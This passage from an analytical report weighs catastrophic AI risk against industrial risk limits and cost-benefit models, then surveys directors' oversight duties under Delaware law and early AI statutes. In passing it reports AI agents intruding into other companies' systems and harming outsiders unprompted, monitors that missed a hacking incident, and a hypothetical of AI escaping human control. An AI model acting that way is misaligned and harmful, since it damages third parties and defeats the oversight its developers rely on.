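The incidents provide no evidence about whether AI will surpass people in every ability that matters for taking power, or whether a failure could grow until nobody could reverse it. Carlsmith's second-to-last step, to which he assigns 40%, starts from a trillion dollars of damage. Nothing that happened in 2026 came near that, so people who thought his figure far too high or too low have little reason to change their minds. The incidents are a much stronger reason to reconsider for anyone who doubted that AI agents would ever harm outsiders without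 being told to.

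## How much risk is tolerable, and what would justify equal priority

What we should do about AI depends on how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Few people would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing, though most would ignore a 1% chance of rain. Regulators of dangerous industries have set limits on how much risk is tolerable, and we can compare the AI estimates with those limits.

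### The limits other industries use

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Between those levels, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies the same test to chemical plants. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, operators had to adopt a safety measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested spending ceiling of ten times the benefit. An operator near the upper limit of tolerable risk might therefore have had to spend up to £16.5 million to prevent one expected death.

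The more people an accident could kill, the less likely it has to be for the risk to be tolerable. The US Bureau of Reclamation owns 360 dams and dikes whose failure could do serious harm. Under its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), the case for action strengthens once a dam's yearly chance of failure exceeds 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100,000 if a failure could kill 100 people. The threshold keeps falling in proportion as the possible death toll rises, until it reaches 1 in a million. Below that level, the Bureau thinks its money would usually do more good at other dams.

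The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also sets stricter probability limits for more severe failures. Under its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that could kill many people must be about 100 times rarer than one that could kill or seriously injure a few. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1997) proposed a limit on how often a reactor's core is damaged, an event that need not kill anyone.

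| Activity | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, Britain | Risk of death, per plant per year | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| Nuclear power, US | Core damage, per reactor per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Dams, US | Failure, per dam per year | 1 in 10,000 for up to 10 deaths; 1 in 1 million for 1,000 or more |
| Airliners, US | Each kind of catastrophic system failure, per flight hour | About 1 in 1 billion |

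The aviation figure is less extreme than it looks. It dates from the 1960s, when British regulators working on Concorde assumed one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems. They later divided that tenth among an assumed 100 kinds of catastrophic failure. An airliner that flew 3,000 hours a year and only just met the limit for each of the 100 would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of a catastrophic system failure each year.

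### AI on the same scale

If the chance of a disaster over N years is p, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/N). The table applies this formula to a 1% and a 10% chance over 75 years, and to the 10% chance over five years that experts in the MIT-led Delphi study gave for many AI risks.

| Estimate | Yearly chance | Compared with 1 in 10,000 | Compared with 1 in 1 million |
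|---|---|---|---|
| 1% over 75 years | 1 in 7,500 | 1.3 times as high | 130 times as high |
| 10% over 75 years | 1 in 710 | 14 times as high | 1,400 times as high |
| 10% over 5 years | 1 in 48 | 210 times as high | 21,000 times as high |

A 1% chance of extinction over 75 years is therefore slightly above what ONR would accept from a single plant. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction through AI was 0.38% by 2100, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. Their estimate for extinction through nuclear war comes to about 1 in 105,000 a year. Even on these fairly sceptical forecasts, both risks would fall in ONR's middle band, where operators have to do everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

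Saeri and colleagues write that many risk governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable". MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), put the risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds". Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group behind the study, compared them with nuclear power and aviation.

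The arithmetic supports them, but the comparison is rough. In their study, an outcome could count as catastrophic if it did $100 billion of damage but killed nobody, whereas the limits for dams concern deaths. Saeri and colleagues also say that their figures summarise what experts believe and that 10% is not an objective threshold. The industrial limits apply to one plant or dam, while the AI estimates cover a whole industry. If 400 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, the chance of at least one such accident in a year would be about 4%, though no number of reactor accidents could kill everybody.

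A more basic objection, that engineers calculate the risk of a dam failing while the figures for AI are opinions, is only partly true. The Bureau of Reclamation generally gets its probabilities from structured questioning of experts, who break a failure into steps and multiply the chances, much as Carlsmith did for AI. But its experts can inspect the dam and use about 60 past cases to estimate deaths, while nobody forecasting an AI takeover has anything similar. The Bureau also lets a dam stay above its risk guideline if there is a good case for it, and makes no claim about what risk society in general should accept.

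So these limits cannot prove that the risk from AI is intolerable, but they do put the burden of proof on the operator, who has to show that a plant is safe before running it. If expert opinion is too weak to establish a 10% risk from AI, it is also too weak to establish that the risk is below 1 in a million.

We can't simply extend the rule for large accidents to extinction either. Without its floor, the dam guideline would allow an accident that kills eight billion people no more than once in eight trillion years. Ten-kilometre asteroids hit the Earth about 80,000 times as often. Regulators also disagree about how to treat very large accidents. HSE came to prefer a plain count of expected deaths after research questioned giving large accidents extra weight. Extinction may still deserve extra weight because nobody would be left to recover, but that is an ethical judgement that the industrial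 limits don't settle.

AI companies mostly do not set limits of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats a risk threshold, usually a number, as one of several ways to define acceptable risk. Companies more often use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain things. Some also judge a model by how much risk it adds to what is already available, a practice that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds inconsistent. This practice can also hide a steady rise in risk. If each of ten models adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, total risk grows to 2.6 times its starting level. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never agreed on a tolerable level of AI risk, and that talk of an arms race has taken the place of such an agreement and lowered standards.

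### What the risk would be worth in money

Cost-benefit analysis estimates how much a reduction in risk is worth, without needing a fixed limit on tolerable risk. Economists start from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is roughly the value US government agencies use.

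At the same rate, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than American output per head. For about 340 million Americans it comes to $34 trillion, slightly more than the country's yearly gross domestic product (GDP). But nobody knows how to remove the whole risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, therefore modelled what it would be worth spending to remove part of it. His main case assumes that:

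- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, in a single event about ten years from now
- no amount of money could remove more than half of that risk
- spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part
- a life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

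| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere between zero and 2%. The average justified spending was 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was justified in about 65% of the runs, and no spending was justified in 33%. He told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and that this was far more than anyone was spending.

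None of this depends on the interests of people who might live thousands of years from now. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think democratic governments cannot base policy on those interests, because the same reasoning would demand extreme sacrifices from everyone alive today. They argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

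The least certain part of Jones's model is how much safety spending reduces the risk. Nobody has measured how far a billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of extinction, so his figure is an assumption. That assumption matters most when the risk is low. By his approximate formula, the best level of spending falls to zero once the risk over the decade is below about 0.33%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly over time, is only about 0.05% a decade, so the formula would justify no spending. The 3% estimate from the tournament's AI experts, spread the same way, is just above the threshold.

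However, removing a tenth of a 0.05% risk would still be worth about $170 billion to Americans. Spending falls to zero only because, in the main case, removing that much risk would cost roughly $10 trillion. If cheaper measures exist, such as better isolation of the computers used for dangerous tests, they could be worth taking even on the superforecasters' figures. Jones's result is a good argument against spending almost nothing, but a poor guide to whether the right figure is 1% of GDP or 15%.

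### Tiny probabilities, present harms and the cost of delay

Expected-value arguments can favour a tiny chance of a huge benefit over a certain, substantial one. Suppose a project has a one in a trillion chance of saving ten quadrillion future people. Its expected value is 10,000 lives, so it would rank above a project certain to save 9,000. Anybody could win an argument this way by inventing a large enough number, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging".

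This is a serious objection to arguments that rely on trillions of future people. It is much weaker against Jones, who counts only people alive today, which limits the stakes. A one in a trillion chance of saving all eight billion is worth less than a hundredth of a life. A 1% probability is also not tiny. The average American has about a 0.9% chance of dying in a given year, and many people buy life insurance. The objection still applies to anyone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone but wants that risk to dominate policy because the loss would be so large.

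Money and attention are also limited, so governments that prioritise AI's existential risk could neglect climate change or the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no such neglect among the public, but a large government budget for AI risk would have to take much of its money from other uses. Jones's average of 8.1% of GDP would cost the United States about $2.5 trillion a year. The Delphi experts also considered familiar harms serious. Even with reasonable precautions, they gave a 12% chance of catastrophic environmental harm from AI within five years and an 11% chance of catastrophic inequality and unemployment.

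Priority should depend on how much risk a given sum would remove, calculated the same way for every threat, so two threats can deserve equal priority without being equally likely. Suppose nuclear war has a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe and AI a 2% chance, and a billion dollars would cut the first risk by a fiftieth or the second by a tenth. The money would remove 0.08 percentage points of risk from nuclear war or 0.2 from AI, so it should go to AI, even though AI is the smaller danger. If the two effects were reversed, it should go to nuclear war. Saeri and colleagues found that experts expected reasonable precautions to cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities from 21.5% to about 12%, which is some reason to think AI risks can be reduced. However, the experts did not all have the same precautions in mind, and nobody has tested whether those precautions would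 work.

Slowing AI down would also have drawbacks. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths, or 0.075% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% would probably reject the delay, while someone who puts it at 10% might accept it even if it removed only a small part of the risk.

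In an earlier model of this trade-off, Jones found that people might reasonably accept quite large risks of extinction if AI also made them live longer. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a commentary on that model for non-economists, adds the option of pausing to work on safety and allows the economy to grow without advanced AI. That growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people give up less by waiting. A pause is only worthwhile if it reduces the risk, and it may not if one company stops while its rivals carry on. Jones told Gilson that the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to race even if all would be better off slowing down.

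### Deciding without an agreed probability

A government or a board may have to act before anyone settles whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. One option is precaution, which means guarding against the worst outcome without waiting for proof that it is likely. Regulators already do this to some extent. ONR's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) allows inspectors to concentrate on the hazard itself when it is high or when knowledge of the risk is uncertain. The FAA requires that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe.

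A decision-maker who follows the FAA's rule doesn't need a probability for extinction, but does have to decide which outcomes are unacceptable and look for single points of failure. For example, Anthropic would break the rule if it relied only on the monitor that would have missed its worst hacking incident. But precaution applied without limit can forbid every option, since releasing a powerful model might cause a disaster and withholding it might lead to deaths in a pandemic it could have helped to stop. A sensible version requires a credible account of how the harm would happen and also counts the dangers of inaction.

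Another approach is to avoid choices that nobody can undo. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but not one that others have downloaded. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that delaying adoption of a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible.

The value of waiting depends on what people learn in the meantime. Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing $20 billion of benefits, and a 10% chance of doing $100 billion of irreversible damage. Releasing it now is worth $8 billion on average. Waiting a year reduces the benefits to $18 billion, but if tests during that year show for certain whether the system is safe, the company can avoid releasing an unsafe one, and the average rises to $16.2 billion. If the tests show nothing and the company releases the system anyway, the average falls to $6.2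 billion. Someone who wants to keep options open therefore has to ask which tests would change the decision. METR's doubts about current methods for detecting misalignment are a reason to improve the tests before relying on a pause.

Decision-makers can also agree in advance to act on warning signs. The Bureau of Reclamation ranks its dams from immediate to low priority, partly by whether there is direct evidence that a failure has begun. When it has little confidence in a risk estimate, it first tries to learn more, and when it is confident that the risk is high, it concentrates on reducing the risk. Capability thresholds for AI work similarly. Decision-makers must choose the sign and the response beforehand, and be able to detect the sign in time. Detecting it in time may be the hardest part with AI, since METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed one such threshold.

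## What general company law asks of directors

Company law mostly governs how directors reach their decisions and whose interests they serve. It sets no limit on how much risk a company may create, so a board could accept a large risk to the public and still comply with company law.

Delaware law matters most here, because directors answer to the law of the state where their company is incorporated, wherever it does business. Meson, a corporate lawyer at a New York investment bank, writes that roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are incorporated in Delaware. Almost all the companies closest to building AI that improves itself are also incorporated there, according to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*.

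### Whom directors serve, and when courts step in

Directors are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to look after someone else's interests. Their duty of care requires them to pay attention and inform themselves before they decide. Their duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own. They owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, but not to customers or the general public, who have to rely on other laws.

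Courts rarely ask whether a board's decision was wise. Under the business judgment rule, they don't overturn informed decisions that directors make in good faith and without a conflict of interest. Chancellor William Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, explained that a judge cannot hold directors liable just for a decision the judge considers "stupid" or even "irrational", as long as the directors used a rational process or tried in good faith to advance the company's interests. He thought judges and juries were badly equipped to second-guess business decisions, and that investors would suffer if they tried. If shareholders want better judgement from the board, they can elect other directors.

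Delaware also lets a company's charter, its founding document, excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many charters do. A charter cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders seeking damages usually have to prove one of those.

The other rule is that a claim against directors for harming the company belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to bring it. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) must first give detailed reasons to doubt that a majority of the board could decide impartially whether to sue. Many cases fail at this stage, before the shareholder has any right to question witnesses. If the suit succeeds, the money goes to the company.

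### The duty of oversight, from Caremark to SolarWinds

The business judgment rule covers decisions, but a board can also do harm by never finding out what is going on. The leading case on this involved Caremark International, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees. It had consulting and research contracts with doctors, some of whom prescribed its products. Federal law forbade companies to pay for referrals of patients on the public insurance schemes Medicare and Medicaid. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and had to pay about $250 million, and shareholders sued to recover the money from its directors.

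In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court had said that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to run "a corporate system of espionage". Allen thought boards in 1996 could no longer read this as permission to stay uninformed. Directors had to try in good faith to ensure that the company had a system for bringing them important information, including on whether the company was obeying the law. But he would hold them liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" to do so. He called the claims against Caremark's own directors "extremely weak" and approved a settlement that consisted mainly of new compliance procedures.

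In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and made oversight part of the duty of loyalty. Directors breach it in one of two ways:

- they completely fail to set up any system for reporting or control
- they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings.

The test in both cases is bad faith, so directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job, not if they were merely careless. The bank in *Stone* had paid $50 million in fines because its employees broke a law against money laundering, but its directors won. Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019) recalls in *Marchand v. Barnhill* that the directors had devoted considerable resources to complying with that law and had set up numerous procedures for doing so.

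Strine's own case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker. Three people died in a listeria outbreak in 2015, and the company had to recall all its products and lay off more than a third of its workforce. According to the shareholder's complaint, inspectors had reported problems at its factories since 2009, and Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew this, but the board minutes do not mention listeria until two days after the first recall. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule that managers must pass on bad results.

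The directors pointed out that Blue Bell had safety manuals, paid for audits and underwent government inspections. Strine answered that these showed what managers were doing, but the duty required a system for informing the board. Blue Bell made little except ice cream, so food safety was "essential and mission critical". The court did not find the directors liable, but it let the case go ahead, and few oversight claims had got that far.

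The court also revived a claim against two executives. The shareholder had to show that a majority of directors could not judge the matter impartially, and he had been one short. The court decided that one more director was too close to the chief executive's family, which had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after that director.

Boeing's shareholders made a similar argument after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Meson notes that the board had no committee for aircraft safety, received no regular safety reports and failed to act after the first crash, in 2018. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed claims under both branches of the duty, and the directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle them.

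The McDonald's decision of 2023 extended the duty to officers, the senior executives who run a company day to day. The case arose from allegations of sexual misconduct and a bad workplace culture, and the defendant was the head of human resources. Officers must watch for problems within their own areas and report serious ones upwards. At an AI company, the duty would presumably apply to whoever is in charge of safety.

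The SolarWinds case is the closest to AI, because it concerned software. Russian hackers corrupted the company's software updates and used them to get into its customers' networks, including those of several federal agencies. Shareholders argued that the board had neglected cybersecurity. Reynolds (2022) reports that the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim even though cybersecurity was mission-critical for an online software provider. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in May 2023.

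The shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith or that SolarWinds broke the law. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* explains that surviving oversight claims have generally involved violations of laws or regulations. Courts treat business risk differently, because shareholders invest in companies partly so that directors will take such risks. Citigroup's directors, for example, escaped liability after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages.

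A danger to the public is harder to classify if no regulation covers it. Blue Bell and Boeing both put lives at risk, but regulators had set rules for food and aircraft, so neither case shows what a court would do about a lethal product that nobody regulated.

### Is loss of control "mission-critical" for an AI developer?

Stanford Law School applies this line of cases to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes the way it improves itself, so that each version is better at building the next. It argues that safety and controllability are "a plausible candidate" for mission-critical status at a company whose main product depends on such a system. Like Blue Bell, a frontier developer depends almost entirely on one kind of product, its models and what it builds on them. If it lost control of a model, it could lose its customers, its permission to operate and possibly the whole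 business.

The article also argues that poor oversight of these systems is often deliberate. A company might switch off permanent logs to make a system run faster, or let a model deploy its own code changes without human approval. Monitoring is expensive, so a company that does without it has usually weighed the cost. If the board minutes show that someone told the directors a design would make the system impossible to monitor, and they went ahead without asking for controls, a shareholder would have some evidence of bad faith.

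Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* notes that the SolarWinds judgment left room for directors to be liable in an "extreme hypothetical" even if no law was broken. On its reading, the judgment leaves the most room for this where a company relies heavily on something, the risk is widespread, and non-binding industry rules suggest a duty to act. An AI developer could fit that description. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* reports that courts have also become more receptive to oversight claims in the past few years.

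However, no court has held that loss-of-control risk is mission-critical, as Stanford Law School acknowledges. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, finds that courts have given little specific guidance on directors' duties concerning AI. A judge could reasonably follow SolarWinds and treat the danger as a business risk. The directors could say that experts disagree about whether the danger exists, and that they relied in good faith on those who thought it small. The business judgment rule also normally protects trade-offs such as saving money on monitoring.

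Leading developers would probably also have a good defence on the first branch. They employ safety staff and test their models before release, and Anthropic publishes long reports on the risks. General Motors' directors won a case in 2015 over faults in the company's cars that had killed customers, because the company had a system for reporting risks to the board and the shareholders argued only that it should have been better. An AI company's directors would still need to show that bad news reached them, unlike Blue Bell's board, which had heard about a favourable audit but not about the positive listeria tests.

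Ignored warnings may therefore be the greater danger for these directors. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI leaves the bad-faith standard unchanged but affects how directors can prove good faith. They cannot consciously disregard a warning they never received, but evidence that the monitoring is failing is also a warning, even if it reveals no particular wrongdoing. On that view, Anthropic's directors should not ignore METR's finding that the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared, and OpenAI's should ask why the company took months to discover some of its agents' intrusions. A director who asks and gets a serious answer is probably safe, even if the answer later turns out to be wrong.

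The mission-critical argument is persuasive about what a developer's board must know. It would be very hard to defend a board that received no regular reports on whether its company could control its models. The argument is much weaker on what the board must then decide, because a court that called the risk mission-critical would still apply the bad-faith test.

### A duty to the company when the danger is to everyone

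Directors' duty of oversight protects the company rather than the public, though the cases can easily suggest otherwise. Three people died because of Blue Bell's ice cream, but the claim in *Marchand* was for the company's losses. A danger to outsiders matters to this duty because it may cost the company money or put it in breach of the law.

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to widen the duty. He argued that sensible investors own shares in many companies, so a board that serves its shareholders should consider their whole portfolios. Those portfolios rise and fall with the economy, and he said Meta was making money in ways that harmed the economy, for example by damaging teenagers' mental health and spreading false information about vaccines. Economists call such costs, which a business imposes on others without paying for them, negative externalities. McRitchie also pointed out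 that Meta had cited $5 billion of spending on safety but spent $44 billion in 2021 buying back its own shares.

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), holding that directors of a Delaware company owe their duties to its shareholders as investors in that one company. He considered this principle so basic that no court had felt the need to state it.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can release an AI model that has a 95% chance of doubling the company's value and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that all the world's shares, including this company's, are worth $100 trillion, and that the release would not affect any other company's value unless it killed everyone.

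| Whose interests count | Average result of releasing the model |
|---|---|
| The company's shareholders, as owners of its shares | Gain of $0.9 trillion |
| Investors who own a share of every company | Loss of $4.05 trillion |
| All eight billion people alive | 400 million deaths |

The release is worthwhile by the first measure if the risk of extinction is below 50%, and by the second only if the risk is below about 1%. The first measure counts extinction as a loss of $1 trillion, the same as bankruptcy. It leaves out the shareholders' own deaths because the duty protects them only as owners of the company's shares.

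McRitchie's approach would have narrowed this gap, though it still counts only money. Laster was sceptical of it and thought he had no power to adopt it. He also doubted that Delaware could regulate externalities through company law, because companies that disliked the rules could incorporate in another state. He pointed out that companies that want to serve wider interests can say so in their charters, and that one form of company, the public benefit corporation, exists for this purpose.

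The judgment limits what shareholders can force a board to do, but a board may still choose to protect outsiders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that the business judgment rule gives directors wide discretion to do so, especially if they explain the decision in terms of the company's long-term interests. It adds that boards already consider what diversified investors want in practice, and that Laster went too far in insisting on a single-company focus. Directors who turn down a dangerous project therefore face little legal risk, although shareholders may vote them out.

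Under Delaware law, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly have the company break the law for profit. Some economists have argued that a company should break the law whenever the profit exceeds the likely penalty. Laster wrote that this argument "gets an F in a class on Delaware corporate law". If a safety rule carried a fine of $1 million and ignoring it would earn $1 billion, the directors would still have to obey it. A statute on AI safety could therefore affect a board much more than the size of its penalties suggests, but this duty adds nothing where no statute applies.

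### A 5% warning in the boardroom

Suppose the head of safety at an AI developer tells the board that the company's next model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in which AI systems escape human control and kill at least a tenth of humanity. The company is an ordinary Delaware corporation with no special purpose in its charter, and no law forbids the project.

The directors must take the warning seriously. No case lists the steps, but a careful board would ask what period the 5% covers, what evidence it rests on, who in the company disagrees and which safeguards would lower it. It would probably also want an outside opinion. It would then decide, record its reasons and have the head of safety report again as the work went on. It would also have to check whether any law required the company to test the model or tell a regulator about the risk.

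Legally, the worst thing the directors could do is note the report and take no action, or signal that they would rather not receive another, because that would look like conscious disregard of a warning. If the head of safety is an officer, she has her own duty to report such a danger to the board, so a chief executive who told her to keep quiet would be asking her to breach that duty.

Once they have informed themselves, the directors have a wide choice. They may cancel the model, postpone it or spend heavily on safeguards, even if a competitor gets ahead. They may also proceed with it, and the business judgment rule will probably protect them if they honestly conclude that the true risk is far below 5%, or that careful release would benefit the company in the long run.

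A harder case is a board that believes the 5% and goes ahead anyway because the expected profit is so large. Most people would be appalled, but these directors informed themselves, broke no law and sincerely thought the decision was good for the company, which is roughly what the business judgment rule requires. A judge might look for a way to call this bad faith, perhaps by treating a danger to so many lives as something other than a business risk, but existing cases give no clear basis for doing so.

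Who could sue afterwards depends on what happens.

| Outcome | Who could sue |
|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | Probably nobody, because the company has lost nothing |
| AI agents damage other businesses, and the company pays large fines and compensation | Victims could sue the company; shareholders could sue the directors on its behalf |
| A disaster kills millions of people and bankrupts the company | Victims could claim against what is left of the company; creditors could pursue the directors on its behalf |
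| Everyone dies | Nobody |

The 5% report would be important evidence in the second and third rows. Delaware shareholders can ask to inspect a company's records before they sue, which is how the plaintiff in *Marchand* learned what was missing from Blue Bell's minutes. The directors would have a much stronger defence if the minutes showed a long discussion and new safeguards than if they recorded only that the board had received the report.

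Victims could bring ordinary claims, for example that the company was negligent or its product defective, without having to show that the directors had breached a duty to the company. Petrin thinks courts can still deal with most harm from AI this way, because it can usually be traced to a failure in design, testing or supervision. He expects gaps where everyone took reasonable care and the system still did something unforeseeable, or where the law requires an intention that no human had.

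Lawsuits deter companies less as the possible disaster grows. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay at most a fifth of it, so its shareholders have no financial reason to worry about the rest. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue, pay compensation or hear the case. Directors who thought only about being sued would worry more about a large data leak than about human extinction. In practice they would also have ordinary human reasons to prevent extinction, but company law does not create those reasons.

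A shareholder could ask a court to block the release without waiting for a disaster, but would face the business judgment rule again. Other people, such as the company's neighbours or a foreign government, could not enforce the directors' duties at all. To help prevent extinction, the law needs rules that someone can enforce before the release.

### What happened when campaigners tried this with climate change

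Lawyers have had a similar argument about climate change for a decade. In 2016 two Australian barristers, Noel Hutley and Sebastian Hartford-Davis, wrote an opinion for a think tank on whether directors could be liable for ignoring it. They concluded that many climate risks were foreseeable, and that directors who failed to consider them could be in breach of their duty of care and diligence. In 2019 they added that directors' exposure to climate litigation was increasing, probably exponentially. In 2021 they warned that companies could also be liable for promising to reach net zero emissions without reasonable grounds.

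These opinions were influential among Australian regulators and company directors, but they are advice from barristers and do not bind any court. They also rest on the danger to the company itself, such as a flood destroying a factory or new laws making a coal mine worthless.

The argument is easier to make under Australian law than in Delaware. By statute, Australian directors must take the degree of care a reasonable person would take in their position. A claimant need not prove bad faith, so an Australian court could find a director careless about AI where a Delaware court would find no bad faith. A public regulator can also bring the case. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, notes that a director's circumstances include any potential breach of the law by the company. He expects directors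 increasingly to need to know how their company uses AI and what the risks are.

ClientEarth, an English environmental law charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, tried in 2023 to bring a derivative claim against the oil company's 11 directors. It argued that their plan for moving away from fossil fuels was inadequate and put the company's value at risk. English law requires directors to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders and, in doing so, to consider the effect of its operations on the community and the environment.

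The High Court refused to let the claim go ahead. The judge held that directors have to balance many considerations, and that ClientEarth had not shown that no reasonable board could have chosen Shell's approach. He also suspected that ClientEarth, a charity with 27 shares, was mainly pursuing its own policy aims and not the interests of the shareholders as a whole. A group that bought a few shares in an AI company to challenge its safety plans would probably meet the same objections.

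Claimants in a climate case also have advantages they would lack in a case about AI and extinction. Scientists broadly agree that people are warming the planet, and companies can estimate what a given amount of warming would cost them. The damage builds up over decades while courts continue to function. ClientEarth had these advantages and still could not get past the first stage, so a claim that directors are ignoring a disputed risk of extinction looks much weaker. A claim about familiar harms, such as intrusions into other companies' computers, would be closer to what Hutley and Hartford-Davis had in mind.

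### Developers, suppliers, investors and users

All of this applies most directly to boards of frontier developers, whose staff are the first to see the warning signs.

Directors of a company that sells chips or rents out data centres have to oversee the company's own legal obligations, such as export controls, and the danger of depending on a few very large customers. The oversight cases do not require them to supervise how a customer trains its models. They may refuse to supply a developer they consider reckless, and the business judgment rule would protect that choice too.

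Investors' boards are likewise responsible for their own company's money, so they have a duty to understand what it could lose. An investor with a large stake can often achieve more by voting its shares than by going to court. Big fund managers that own part of nearly every listed company have a financial reason to care about damage to the whole economy, but under *McRitchie* they cannot sue a developer's directors for neglecting that interest. An investor's representative on the developer's board owes the developer the same duties as every other director does.

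Most companies buy AI rather than build it. Extinction hardly belongs on their boards' agendas, since a supermarket or an insurer can do almost nothing about it. The boards' oversight duty covers more ordinary failures, and Meson thinks it almost certainly applies where AI makes decisions about credit, hiring or insurance, or screens a bank's customers for money laundering. Directors need someone to check whether a language model does what the company relies on it to do, but they don't need to know how it works.

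These companies cannot pass the responsibility to their AI vendors. Meson cites a market analysis which found that 88% of vendors limit their liability to the monthly subscription fee. Regulators also tend to pursue the company that used the system. In July 2025, for example, the Attorney General of Massachusetts reached a settlement with a student loan company whose AI models had disadvantaged some applicants because of their race or immigration status. Vendors may also be liable, since a federal court in California has allowed job applicants to argue that the software company Workday acted as an agent of the employers who used its AI to screen them.

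Many boards seem poorly prepared even for this. Bell cites a 2025 PwC survey of 638 US directors, in which 35% said their boards had made AI part of their oversight work and 38% thought the board did not receive enough education about AI.

The first case about a self-improving system may well involve one of these companies. Stanford Law School suggests that a medium-sized logistics firm whose routing software rewrites its own code overnight could be a clearer test than a famous laboratory. If the software failed and the lorries stopped, the losses would be easy to measure, and a court could ask whether anyone had told the board that the software was changing itself. The court could decide that without taking a view on whether AI threatens humanity.

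## Statutes, official commitments and disclosure rules that reach the board

Directors of a Delaware company must not knowingly let it break the law, even when that would be profitable. Once a legislature writes a rule about AI catastrophe, even a director who thinks the risk is far-fetched can no longer give it little attention. California, New York and the European Union now have such rules. They mostly require developers to write down how they manage the risk, tell officials when something goes wrong and not mislead anyone. None of them sets a maximum yearly probability of disaster like the ones regulators set for dams.

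### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

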